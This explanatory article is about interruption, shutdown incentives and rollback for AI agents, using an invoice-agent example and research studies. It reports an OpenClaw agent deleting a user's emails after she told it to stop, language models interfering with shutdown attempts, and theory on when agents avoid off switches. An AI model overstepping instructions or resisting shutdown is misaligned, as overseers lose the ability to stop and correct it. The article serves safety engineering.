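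The agent probably ignored Yue's messages because none of them matched OpenClaw's abort triggers. Apart from the /stop command, only six words triggered an abort: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". Each had to be the whole message. OpenClaw would therefore have passed Yue's messages to the model as ordinary text. Its developers changed this code soon afterwards. PC Gamer quotes a reply to Yue claiming that "stop" on its own would have worked.

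Yue's account of the lost instruction is also plausible, but no published logs from the run confirm either explanation. PC Gamer suggested the incident might not be real. The developers evidently took the report seriously, since the revised software recognises all three of her messages. OpenClaw's (2026) release notes list "do not do that" among the changes.

Reports of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number at hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempted deletion. A command in the screenshot was meant to move emails to the trash if they were older than 15 February and not on a list to keep, so "entire inbox" may be an exaggeration.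 Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover them.

Two protections in the incident depended on wording. The instruction to ask first existed only in the conversation, so compaction could remove it. A runtime rule that blocked deletions without approval would have survived compaction. The stop command required an exact phrase, and it still does. OpenClaw's current list includes "halt" but no longer "wait", and "stop deleting my emails" isn't on it. Treating every message that contains "stop" as a stop command would sometimes halt the agent by mistake, for instance when a user asks it to add a stop to a travel plan. A separate stop button would avoid both missed commands and accidental halts.

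### Learning to avoid interruptions

A working stop button may still fail if the agent acts to prevent its use. In experiments, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Theoretical work helps explain when an agent has a reason to do this.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) studies reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. In the paper's model, a person interrupts the agent by temporarily replacing its chosen action with another. The agent is safely interruptible if these interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do when left alone. This definition does not cover whether the agent stops in a safe state.

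Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over all possible actions a′

Sarsa target = r + γ Q(s′, a′), for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

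Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

Suppose a warehouse robot can earn a reward of 6 by working indoors, or go into the yard and earn 10 by loading a truck. It rains on half of its trips to the yard, and a person then makes it drive back inside for a reward of 0. Going through the door earns nothing, and the discount factor γ is 1. Q-learning uses the best action available in the yard, so it assigns going outside a value of 10. Sarsa uses the actions the robot actually takes, including the imposed ones, so it assigns an average value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Because this is less than the 6 available indoors, the Sarsa robot learns to avoid the yard, where people interrupt it, and stays inside even on dry days.

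Orseau and Armstrong also give a version of Sarsa that has the property. Its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the person imposed. In the example, once the robot has learned to load the truck, going outside is again worth 10.

The result for Q-learning requires the agent to observe the full state of its environment and keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions must not prevent it from exploring. The interruption must also replace the agent's action, not just spoil the outcome. If the robot chose to load the truck and a person locked the truck half the time, Q-learning would also learn a value of 5.

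The result does not transfer directly to agents built on language models. Developers often train these models by scoring whole runs and making the actions in successful runs more likely. If an interrupted run counts as a failure, training discourages whatever led to the interruption, which could be the mistake itself or leaving the mistake where a person would see it. A model may also have learned from its training text what an off switch does, and could avoid one without ever having been interrupted.

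### The off-switch game

An agent might leave its off switch alone because it expects a person to use it well. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyses an agent that wants to benefit a person but is unsure whether a planned action will do so. The agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to stop it. The analysis assigns switching off a value of 0.

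Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately has an expected value of

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

A perfect judge allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The agent gains 4 by leaving the decision to the person, who knows something it does not. Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

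0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

At an error rate of 10%, this is 6.8, still well above 4. The advantage ends at e = 1/3. Above that, an agent pursuing the best outcome for the person will do better by ignoring them.

The type of error matters too. A tired clerk who approves everything blocks no actions, good or bad, so deferring is worth 4, the same as acting immediately. If waiting reduced that value even slightly, the agent would have a reason not to ask. If the clerk refuses everything, deferring is worth 0.

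A more confident agent has less to gain from asking. If it believes the action is good with probability 0.99, it expects 9.7 from acting and 9.9 from deferring to a perfect judge. That advantage disappears if the judge is wrong about 2% of the time. If the agent is overconfident and the true probability is still 0.8, it would bypass a clerk who is wrong 10% of the time, even though letting that clerk decide would raise the true expected value from 4 to 6.8.

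These calculations assume that the agent's only aim is to benefit the person, that it knows how often the person is wrong, and that the switch works. They also assume that switching off does no harm, which is not true of an agent halfway through a payment. If a stop in the bad case does 5 units of harm, deferring to a perfect judge is worth 7 instead of 8. Orseau and Armstrong make different assumptions. Their agent need not aim to benefit anyone, but its learning method must disregard interruptions. Neither analysis shows that a particular language model meets its conditions.

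Ryan Carey's 2018 paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows that errors in an agent's model of what people value can remove its incentive to accept shutdown. He therefore argues for systems in which shutdown depends on one small, verified component rather than on everything the agent believes. For the invoice agent, that component could be the runtime's block on new tool calls, which works regardless of the model's incentives. The block protects the company only if the agent cannot change or bypass the runtime.

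## How a new module breaks recovery without causing an error

Blocking the invoice agent's new tool calls stops all payments only if each payment takes effect as soon as the agent makes the call. Suppose the company replaces the agent's payment tool with a module that queues payments at the bank for 8:00 the next morning, because the bank charges less for overnight payments. The module's specification requires the right amount to reach the right account, once, on the next banking day.

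The module passes its tests on the bank's test service. The developers then run the whole agent on fifty old invoices, and every payment arrives the next morning. They also confirm that a checkpoint still loads, drafts-only mode still refuses calls to the payment tool, and the halt command still ends the process.

### Payments waiting at the bank

At 16:00 the agent queues a payment for invoice 4471. At 16:10 a write to the ledger fails, and the runtime restores the checkpoint saved after approval. The rollback routine searches the bank's list of completed transfers for the invoice number to request a refund. The payment is still queued, so the routine finds no transfer and ends without an error. The restored notes predate the payment, so the agent queues it again, and at 8:00 the supplier receives the money twice. An idempotency key could prevent the second payment, but it would not cancel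 the first if the company should not have paid the invoice.

At 16:30 an unusually large invoice switches the agent to drafts only. With the old tool, no money could leave the account after that unless a clerk released it. With the new tool, the bank already holds 40 payments from earlier in the day and will make them all in the morning, including any the agent got wrong. The clerks see only the drafts prepared since 16:30.

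Ending the process at 17:00 doesn't stop the queue either, just as it would not stop a transfer scheduled for Friday.

The new module could have made recovery easier. Until 8:00 the company can cancel a queued payment, which is cheaper and more certain than asking for a refund. But the rollback routine was written for the old tool and never sends a cancellation.

### One false assumption is enough

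A recovery guarantee has the form

A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ ⇒ R

R is the result the company wants, such as "after a rollback, the supplier keeps no money from the abandoned attempt". A₁ to Aₙ are the recovery assumptions. For the invoice agent they include "the checkpoint loads", "the list of completed transfers shows every payment the agent has ordered" and "the bank grants refund requests". The new module makes the assumption about the list false. The supplier might still return the money, but the company can no longer rely on the rollback.

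Testing a module against its specification shows that the module does its own job, but not that assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are still true, unless the specification covers them. In the OpenClaw incident, for example, compaction shortened a long conversation as intended but probably removed the user's instruction to wait.

Small risks add up in a system that changes often. Suppose recovery rests on ten assumptions, the company changes 20 modules a year, and each change has a 0.5% chance of making any given assumption false. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one assumption becomes false within a year is

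1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The inputs are invented, but they show why a company can't ignore a risk just because it is small for each update.

### Eight ways to break an assumption

Rollback assumes that every external effect has a compensating action. Suppose a new module reports each payment to a credit agency that has no way to withdraw reports. After a rollback, the bank refunds the money, but the agency still has the payment on record. Testers can find such effects by logging every outgoing call during a run and looking for calls with no listed compensating action.

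A new module may also store state that a restore does not roll back. A restore might then bring back infected files but keep the record that the cleaned files passed a malware scan. Wu, Li and colleagues demonstrated a bypass of this kind on Hermes, as well as attacks on Cline and LangGraph that led to unauthorised mail forwarding and a double payment. A new scanner that stores its results in a separate database could create the same mismatch in a system that previously restored files and results together. Testers can detect the mismatch by saving a checkpoint, running the module, restoring the checkpoint and comparing every file and record with a copy made at the start.

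A change in data format can affect recovery code long after the rest of the system has adapted. Suppose a new payment module logs amounts in cents, so an 80-euro payment appears as 8000. The ledger tool reads this as cents, but the refund routine still reads it as euros and requests a refund of 8,000 euros, which the bank refuses. Testers can give the refund routine a record written by the new module and check the amount it requests.

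Good error handling can hide the signals that triggers depend on. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when 10% of ledger writes fail, and a new module tries each write up to three times. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of failing, all three fail in only 0.3³ = 2.7% of cases, so the alarm doesn't sound even though the ledger is failing badly. Another module might save a rejected entry in a local file to write later and report success, so a rollback never starts. Testers can make the ledger reject writes at different rates and check when the alarm sounds. Retries are still useful, but the monitor has to count individual attempts.

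Fallback needs a backup that still works after the normal method has failed. Ariane 5's backup unit was identical to the main one and failed for the same reason. An agent might use two models from different providers, one as a backup for the other. If the agent's operator then sends all requests through a new gateway that tracks spending, a gateway failure makes both models unavailable. A test that blocks only the main provider would not reveal this, because the backup would still answer, so testers have to block the gateway as well.

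Halting an agent relies on the assumption that everything it started will also stop. Suppose a new module chases missing invoices by assigning each supplier to a sub-agent on another server. If the module does not register these sub-agents with the runtime, they keep sending emails after the halt. To check for this, testers can halt the agent mid-task and watch the outgoing traffic for longer than the longest interval between the module's jobs.

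All three mechanisms also assume that the agent cannot damage the tools used for recovery. A housekeeping module that deletes files older than 30 days may work as designed and still erase the old version of the invoice reader that the company was keeping for a rollback. A module that lets the agent adjust its own settings might let it raise a trigger's threshold. Testers can check for these problems on a copy of the system by using the module's credentials to try to delete a backup, change the active binding and switch off a trigger, all of which should fail.

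Extra delay can make a correct response useless. Suppose the bank accepts recalls for 60 minutes after a payment. The company's check finds a wrong payment after 40 minutes, and the recall takes another 10. If a new translation module slows the check by 15 minutes, the recall is complete after 65 minutes, five minutes too late. A slower vision module can likewise leave a robot too little distance to brake. Testers can plant a wrong payment and measure the time until the recall is complete.

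One module can break recovery in several of these ways. The payment queue, for example, is outside the recovery boundary, keeps working after a halt, and makes a wrong payment show up later in the bank's records.

### Why nothing fails during the upgrade

The programmer who wrote the refund routine probably never documented that payments take effect at once, since with the old tool they always did. The developers of the new module then had no such requirement to test against. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that when an agent updates itself, passing a check shows that the update complies with the controls that exist at the time, which may omit some of the system's requirements.

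Amazon's warning about rarely used fallbacks applies to other recovery code. If one run in a thousand needs a refund, the new module can process hundreds of invoices before anyone notices the refund routine no longer works. Knight Capital moved a counter that an unused function depended on, and the consequences appeared seven years later.

Wu, Li and colleagues cite a 2026 enterprise survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported losing revenue because of agent failures. However, reversing one action successfully is little evidence that the agent's other actions can be reversed, or that the same action can still be reversed after the next update.

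Testing the module and the runtime separately also misses the fault. One team tests that the module queues payments, another tests that the runtime restores checkpoints, and both tests pass. The fault appears only when a tester queues a payment, restores an earlier checkpoint and waits until the next morning.

### What studies of software failures found

Untested recovery code caused serious failures well before language-model agents existed. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen, severe failures in five systems that store or process data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. These systems had mechanisms for surviving the loss of a component, but 48 of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that they cut off all or most users or lost all or most of their data.

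In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected an error that need not have been serious but mishandled it. The researchers divided these cases by how hard the mistake was to find.

| Mistake in the error-handling code | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| Trivial, such as ignoring the error or leaving a "TODO" note in place of code | 35% |
| Specific to the system, but certain to appear once a test ran the faulty code | 23% |
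| More complex | 34% |

Simple tests or code reviews could have caught the mistakes in 58% of the catastrophic failures. In one case, a "TODO" left in MapReduce's error handling brought down a cluster of 4,000 computers after a rare restart.

Yuan and colleagues studied reported failures, so their sample leaves out the many errors that software handled correctly, and these figures do not show that most error handling fails. HBase accounts for 21 of the 48 catastrophic cases. The study also did not determine whether the faulty code was new, so it cannot show how often an update made working recovery code fail.

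Their findings on triggers are more relevant to new modules. Of all 198 failures, 23% required a configuration change, and most of those changes were valid ones that switched on features, some of them rarely used. Separate tests miss so much because 77% of the failures needed more than one event, and in 88% of those the order mattered. But 90% needed no more than three events, so a test that combines an upgrade, a payment and a restore is about the right length.

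Researchers have begun to collect similar evidence on agents. *When Agents Fail* (2026) analyses 951 posts about bugs developers encountered while building agents. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) examines 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents, and which user actions trigger them. An earlier study of three frameworks did not cover these triggers.

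*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) focuses on bugs that appear only after the model gives a particular response. It draws on the issue trackers of two coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, and two frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. A recovery test that uses one recorded model response can miss such bugs, because the rollback may work after that response and fail when the model calls the tools in a different order.

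All three studies start with problems that people noticed and reported. People have nothing to report about a false recovery assumption until recovery fails, and even then they may report only a symptom, such as a duplicate payment. The studies therefore tend to undercount modules that silently break recovery.

### Stating what each part requires

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way of checking a system one part at a time. Cliff Jones and other computer scientists developed it in the 1980s for programs that run simultaneously. Each part has a contract that states what it requires from its surroundings and what it promises in return. The notation

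⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩

means that if A is true of its surroundings, part M guarantees G. Two contracts can then be combined:

⟨true⟩ P ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ ⇒ ⟨true⟩ P with M ⟨G⟩

In words, if P always provides what M requires, the two together provide what M promises.

The rollback routine guarantees that it will request a refund for every payment made since the checkpoint, provided each payment is on the bank's list of completed transfers by the time the payment tool reports success. The old payment tool met this condition, but the new module guarantees only that the payment will be on the list the next morning. Comparing the routine's assumption with the module's guarantee reveals the conflict before anyone runs the module.

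The table gives a requirement that would catch each of the eight problems, and a way in which the problem could still escape.

| Problem | Requirement that would catch it | How it could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| No compensating action | The module lists its external effects and an inverse for each | Nobody counts a web search as an effect, although it sends data out |
| State outside the boundary | The module keeps its state where the checkpoint covers it | A library inside the module keeps its own cache |
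| Changed format | Recovery code can read the module's records | The format stays the same, but euros become cents |
| Hidden failures | The module reports every failed attempt | The module counts an entry saved for later as a success |
| Shared dependency | The module and the fallback list their dependencies, and the lists do not overlap | Two providers rent computers from the same company |
| Background work | The module registers everything it starts | A registered sub-agent schedules a job with an outside service |
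| Access to recovery tools | The module's credentials cannot change backups, versions or triggers | The module can read a file that contains a stronger token |
| Added delay | The module finishes within a set time | Every module meets its limit, but together they take too long |

Software can automatically compare file formats, permissions and declared dependencies. It misses the cases in the last column because a contract leaves something out or a declaration is incomplete. It would also miss the payment queue if the rollback routine's contract required only that the payment tool "make the payment and report success". The new module meets both requirements, because "make the payment" doesn't specify whether to pay now or tomorrow.

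If a module contains a language model, the runtime has to enforce the module's guarantees, for example by rejecting every call not on its list of effects.

Contracts take time to write, and strict ones can reject useful modules. Rather than reject the payment queue for failing to meet A, the company would do better to change the rollback routine so that it cancels queued payments and requests refunds for completed ones. The upgrade process in *Governed Capability Evolution* checks this relationship, called recovery compatibility.

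### The Boeing 737 MAX

A new function on the Boeing 737 MAX changed what happened when pilots pulled back on the control column. Pulling back raises the aircraft's nose by moving the elevators, which are hinged to the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The stabiliser is larger and sets the aircraft's longer-term balance, or trim. An electric motor moves it in response to the pilots' switches or automatic commands.

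On earlier 737s, a pilot who reacted to a dropping nose by pulling the column back also interrupted any electric trim that was pushing the nose down.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted higher and further forward. According to the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2022), this made the column feel lighter than the rules allow in some unusual manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which trimmed the nose down when a sensor measured a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots often pull back on the column in these manoeuvres, and the existing cutout would then have blocked MCAS, so Boeing disabled the cutout for nose-down trim while MCAS was active.

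Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), an independent commentary, argues that removing the cutout undermined Boeing's assumption about how far out of trim the aircraft could get. Strictly, the cutout was disabled only while MCAS was active, but this meant that pulling back no longer stopped the motor during a faulty MCAS command.

That situation arose on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, false data from a single sensor activated MCAS. The pilots could override it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing a switch reset the function, and five seconds later it trimmed the nose down again. The FAA found that repeated commands could move the stabiliser so far that the pilots could not counter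 it with the elevators alone.

Boeing had expected pilots to cope with a faulty MCAS command. According to AirInsight's summary of the Lion Air findings, the company reasoned that the elevators alone could counter one. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian findings that Boeing assumed pilots would respond with the column, the electric trim and an existing emergency procedure. Boeing also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would restore the trim after each.

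The tests did not cover the situation that MCAS could create. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by an international team of aviation experts, explains that Boeing demonstrated acceptable handling with the stabiliser 0.6 units out of trim. That figure came from three seconds of movement at the normal electric trim rate:

3 s × 0.2 units/s = 0.6 units

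MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 units per second, or 0.81 units in the same three seconds. A single full command at low speed could move it 2.5 units, about four times the tested value.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that Boeing had reused assumptions from an earlier aircraft without adequately checking that they still applied. Descriptions of MCAS were spread across several documents, and the safety assessments did not consistently reflect later changes to it. None of the documents submitted to the regulator contained an evaluation of the function as a whole. An engineer reading only one document could easily have missed the combined effect of the faster trim, the repeated commands and the disabled cutout.

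The disabled cutout was only one of several causes. The replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was miscalibrated, and the crew manual did not describe MCAS. Even so, the crew on the aircraft's previous flight faced the same fault, switched off the trim motor and landed safely. The FAA at first took this as evidence that an average crew could handle the failure with existing procedures, but one successful recovery did not show that other crews would recover in time.

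Boeing's revised software compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and allows only one MCAS activation each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack. It also stops MCAS from moving the stabiliser so far that the pilots could no longer control the aircraft with the column alone.

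## Checking that recovery still works

A contract can state what a recovery routine needs, but someone still has to check each new module against it. *Governed Capability Evolution*, by Xue Qin and colleagues, describes an upgrade process that includes such a check, designed for robots whose skills, such as grasping or placing an object, are separate modules. A new version of a skill stays out of use until it passes a series of checks and trials, and the system can still remove it afterwards.

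### Four checks and a recovery score

| Check | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Can the rest of the system still call the module? | Its inputs, outputs, preconditions and dependencies |
| Policy | Do the existing rules cover everything it can do? | Its permissions, and the share of its modes of operation that some rule restricts |
| Behaviour | Does it act as the system expects? | Success, duration, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries in test runs |
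| Recovery | Can the system still recover if the module fails? | Whether the old version loads, the fallback and safe abort still work, and the monitor recognises the module's failures |

Qin and colleagues give an example of a module that needs the last two checks. A new grasping module succeeds more often than the old one, but it grips 40% harder and no longer checks that the hand is aligned with the object. Every grasp stays below the force limit, so no rule blocks the module. A release tool that measures only speed and errors would approve it. But the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check, so the system may no longer be able to recover from a failed grasp.

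The recovery check combines four ratings into a recovery-readiness score, ρ:

ρ = g(r_rollback, r_fallback, r_abort, r_detect)

The ratings describe how well the system could roll the module back, fall back to something else, abort safely and detect a failure. The paper does not specify the function g that combines them, though the choice can affect whether a module passes. Suppose a module scores 1 for rollback, fallback and abort but only 0.2 for detection. The average is 0.8, which just meets the paper's default threshold for the recovery check, while the minimum is 0.2. The average is misleading here because a rollback triggered by the monitor will not start if the monitor misses the failure. A minimum can be too strict, since a module without a fallback may be acceptable if the system can halt safely.

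A module that fails the interface check is rejected, and one that fails the policy check is either rejected or sent to a person for review. One that behaves poorly is restricted to testing. If recovery is doubtful, the paper's main text allows the module to go live under monitoring that is ready to roll it back, but this protection depends on the rollback that is in doubt. The procedure in the appendix is safer because it keeps such a module in shadow mode.

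### From registration to rollback

The process has seven stages:

1. **Registration.** The version enters the registry with its declared changes, permissions and dependencies, but cannot run yet.
2. **Compatibility validation.** Software applies the four checks. The behaviour check also needs results from the next two stages.
3. **Sandbox evaluation.** The module runs in isolation, first on ordinary tasks and then with noise, delays or missing tools.
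4. **Shadow deployment.** The module receives live inputs alongside the current version but controls nothing.
5. **Gated activation.** The module goes live if its results meet the conditions for that setting. A robot working near people has stricter conditions than a simulated one.
6. **Online monitoring.** The system watches for changes in performance, behaviour and the ability to recover.
7. **Rollback and audit.** If the module gets worse, the system restores the previous version and records what happened.

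In shadow deployment, a candidate version that has not yet gone live runs on the same inputs as the live version, but its outputs are not acted on. A withdrawn invoice reader runs the same way in shadow mode, except that it has already been live. Engineers compare the two versions' outputs, warnings and sequences of steps. Two versions cannot steer the same robot arm at once, so for robots the candidate runs in a simulator in parallel.

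Shadow deployment can reveal mistakes that appear only with real inputs and timing, but it is a weak test of recovery because the candidate never changes anything that needs undoing. The payment module that queues transfers would propose the same amounts and accounts as the old one, so engineers would notice the difference only if they compared when each payment would take effect. Even then, they would not see the refund routine fail to find a queued payment. The comparison also becomes less realistic once the versions choose different actions. For example, if the candidate generates a question for the supplier, the runtime doesn't send it and no answer arrives.

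### Results on a simulated robot arm

Qin and colleagues tested the process on a simulated arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. For each of these three skills, they made six harmless upgrades and eight faulty ones. Screening blocked 18 of the 24 faulty upgrades and none of the 18 harmless ones. Each type of fault produced identical scores in all three skills, so the result amounts to blocking six of eight fault types, and the 24 faulty upgrades shouldn't be counted as independent tests.

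A second experiment ran the arm through six rounds of upgrades, repeated with 15 random seeds (the starting values for the simulation's random events). The table gives averages for the final round. Unsafe activation is the share of activated candidates that led to unsafe behaviour.

| | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Upgrades with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
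| Unsafe activation | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Runs that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the differences between immediate and checked upgrades in unsafe activation (p = 0.003) and rule violations (p = 0.016). The 60% has a standard deviation of 49 points, which is what nine runs at 100% and six at 0% would give, so it probably reflects whether a run happened to receive an unsafe upgrade and would change with a different mix of faulty and harmless candidates.

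The difference in task success is less certain (p = 0.094). The researchers estimate that they would need 25 to 30 seeds to detect a difference of this size reliably. On average, immediate upgrades gained 7.4 percentage points over the original modules and checked upgrades gained 1.9, about a quarter as much. These averages do not support the researchers' claim that checked upgrades keep most of the benefit of upgrading.

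The checks may also be stricter than the first screening test suggests. In an experiment with three deployment settings, they stopped every faulty candidate but probably also refused 54% to 64% of harmless upgrades. The paper calls this figure a "false-accept rate", which would normally mean the share of faulty candidates that went live. But none did, and the accompanying text discusses rejecting harmless candidates.

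The sandbox and shadow stages found different problems. The sandbox accounted for 60% of detections and shadow deployment for the other 40%, including all eight cases per seed in which a module kept retrying unstably. The sandbox found all six recovery problems per seed, as one would expect, because the candidate controls nothing during shadow deployment.

To test rollback, the researchers activated upgrades and then disturbed the arm with sensor noise, slower motors, unfamiliar object positions or all three. Rollback succeeded in 79.6% of 240 attempts according to the results table, or 79.8% in the abstract. About one rollback in five failed, even though the simulator can restore an earlier state instantly. A real arm would have to move back safely, perhaps while holding something.

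### Did the recovery check work?

The experiments don't show that the recovery check can stop a faulty module. Qin and colleagues say they built six recovery faults, two for each skill, for example by removing a rollback function or making failures harder to detect. But the screening table has no row for recovery faults. It lists six interface faults, six policy faults and six behaviour faults, all blocked, and six "marginal" candidates, all accepted.

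Every listed candidate scores at least 0.97 for recovery, well above the threshold of 0.80, so the recovery check did not cause any of the listed rejections. The scores don't show whether the marginal candidates are the recovery faults. If they are, the check missed all six; if not, the table contains no test of the check. Elsewhere, the text says that one accepted candidate had a recovery score of 0.76, which is below the threshold and doesn't match any listed score.

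With all thresholds 10% higher, screening stopped every faulty candidate. The recovery threshold would then have been 0.88, still too low to reject a score of 0.97, so another part of the screening must have stopped the marginal candidates. The researchers claim that removing the recovery check would lower rollback success from 79.6% to 58.3%, a figure they calculated from records of the full process instead of running the system without the check. That drop is hard to explain, because removing a check that rejected nothing should not change which modules go live.

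The sandbox results are more encouraging. The sandbox detected six recovery problems per seed, which may have come from the six marginal candidates, although the paper doesn't link detections to individual candidates. If so, running the modules revealed faults that the recovery score had missed.

The description of the experiments is inconsistent in other ways too. The set-up section specifies five seeds and eight rounds, but the main results use 15 seeds and six rounds, and the rollback test uses five seeds. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the faults to violate the properties their checks measure, so the screening results may not carry over to accidental faults.

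The study did not include tests on a physical robot. Some results may not come from the full physics simulation, because one seed of the upgrade experiment takes 89 milliseconds while physics-based testing takes 2 to 5 seconds per candidate. The study supports testing upgrades before and after activation, but a company could not rely on the study's recovery score to decide whether rollback still works.

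### Injecting faults into agents

Fault injection means deliberately causing an error, such as a crash or a lost reply, to see how the system responds. Engineers who do this to whole services call it chaos engineering. Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft have adopted it, according to *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025). In May 2025 its use on groups of language-model agents was still largely unexplored, according to *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (2025). Several research groups have since tested how agents respond to faults in their tools.

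An agent that fails after a fault may simply be bad at the task. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, therefore ran each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. They calculated

recovery rate = runs that succeed with and without the fault / runs that succeed without it

In the main test, the service carried out a change but its reply never arrived. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs, and the recovery rate was 46.7%. When the software simply retried the call, it duplicated the change in 53.3% of runs.

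Idempotency keys reduced the duplicates only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 tasks used a service that recognised them. The keys prevented every duplicate on those three tasks. The main test used two small Llama models, but Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between normal performance and recovery in newer commercial models.

The timing of the fault also mattered. If it occurred before the service changed anything, the recovery methods performed similarly and caused no duplicates. If it occurred partway through a multi-part change, simple retries, keys and a local log all failed on the workflows tested. If it occurred after the change, keys and checking the service's state helped considerably. A company that tests recovery only with a failed connection is therefore testing the easiest case.

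A better model may not be enough to keep an agent working when its tools fail. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) covers 1,350 combinations of agent, task and fault. When tools failed, the larger of two open models kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. This suggests that the framework's error handling may matter more than model size, but two models are too few to establish this.

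Instructions meant to help an agent recover need testing too. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) gave agents tasks on an isolated copy of GitLab, a service for managing software projects, and injected tool errors. When an agent tried to finish too early, it received either a neutral prompt to take another turn or advice listing the remaining steps. With GPT-4o mini, the advice lowered success from 65.7% to 57.4%.

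In all 20 cases where only the agent with the neutral prompt succeeded, GitLab had returned an instruction to wait before sending more requests. The advised agent gave up without calling another tool, possibly because the advice ended by telling it to report incomplete work if a step remained blocked. The advice also lowered success with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol by about 8 percentage points, but made no clear difference with two other models. A revised version that gave agents more information about what had happened produced 161 correct results in 192 planned runs, compared with 142 for the neutral prompt.

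Gupta also checked the files and issues in GitLab separately from the steps the agents had taken. In 318 of 1,879 runs, the final state was correct but the agent failed other requirements, usually because it skipped required reading or verification. Similarly, a test that checks only the bank account would pass an invoice agent that paid the right amount after a restore without checking that the approval was still valid.

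A test also has to specify how long the fault lasts. The software in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) intercepts the first call to a chosen tool, and a rule determines whether later calls fail too. A retry can overcome a fault that lasts one call, but if the tool stays broken, the system has to fall back or halt.

Testers should record what the agent could see as well as what it did, even when a run succeeds. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two agents can face the same fault and reach the same result with different information. One may see the correct value in a later tool reply, while the other never sees it. If the invoice agent corrects a wrong account number only because the test ledger happens to display the right one, it may miss the same error in another system.

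Developers can repeat these tests when they change a module. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records an agent's tool responses, then reruns the task with one response altered. Calls that match the recording get the recorded responses, and calls go to the real tools once the agent takes a different path. The developer can add a protection and repeat the same fault to see whether it helps. Of five agents, the best passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used a wrong result, so a test that detects only crashes would miss them.

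### Stopping the system mid-task

A crash test needs an independent record, because the crashed system may have lost its own. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted an agent's tool actions at chosen points and kept a separate record at the service the agent was changing. The actions included adding an alert, updating a ticket and changing the state of a case. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses, so every version of the software faced the same requests.

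The complete version checked permissions, logged each action before and after carrying it out, used idempotency keys and queried the service after a crash. Xu then removed some of these protections.

| Version | Repeated actions after a crash or replay | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Three simpler versions | 117 of 200 each | None could recover automatically |
| Complete version | 0 of 200 | Recovered in 300 of 300 tests |
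| Without queries after a crash | 0 of 200 | Could not tell whether the action had happened in 100 of 100 crashes after the action |
| Without the log functions | 0 of 300 | Recovered in 200 of 300 tests |

A company that counted only duplicate payments would have approved the version without queries. That version never acted twice, but after every such crash it couldn't determine whether it had acted at all. With the invoice agent, a clerk would then have to look up each payment at the bank.

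The complete version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When it could not save the required evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved rather than marking them as complete. This is sensible for payments, as long as someone deals with them. Xu built both the software and the test service and used only 24 task designs, so the perfect scores cannot be used to predict how often a real system would recover.

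The invoice company can use the same method with its new payment module on the bank's test service. The table shows four places to stop the agent and what testers should find after a restart.

| Where the agent stops | Correct result |
|---|---|
| After approval, before the payment request | One payment, if the approval is still valid |
| After the bank queues the payment, before its reply arrives | The agent finds the queued payment and does not send another |
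| After the reply, before the ledger entry | One payment and one matching ledger entry |
| While a sub-agent is working | No duplicate work by the old sub-agent and a new one |

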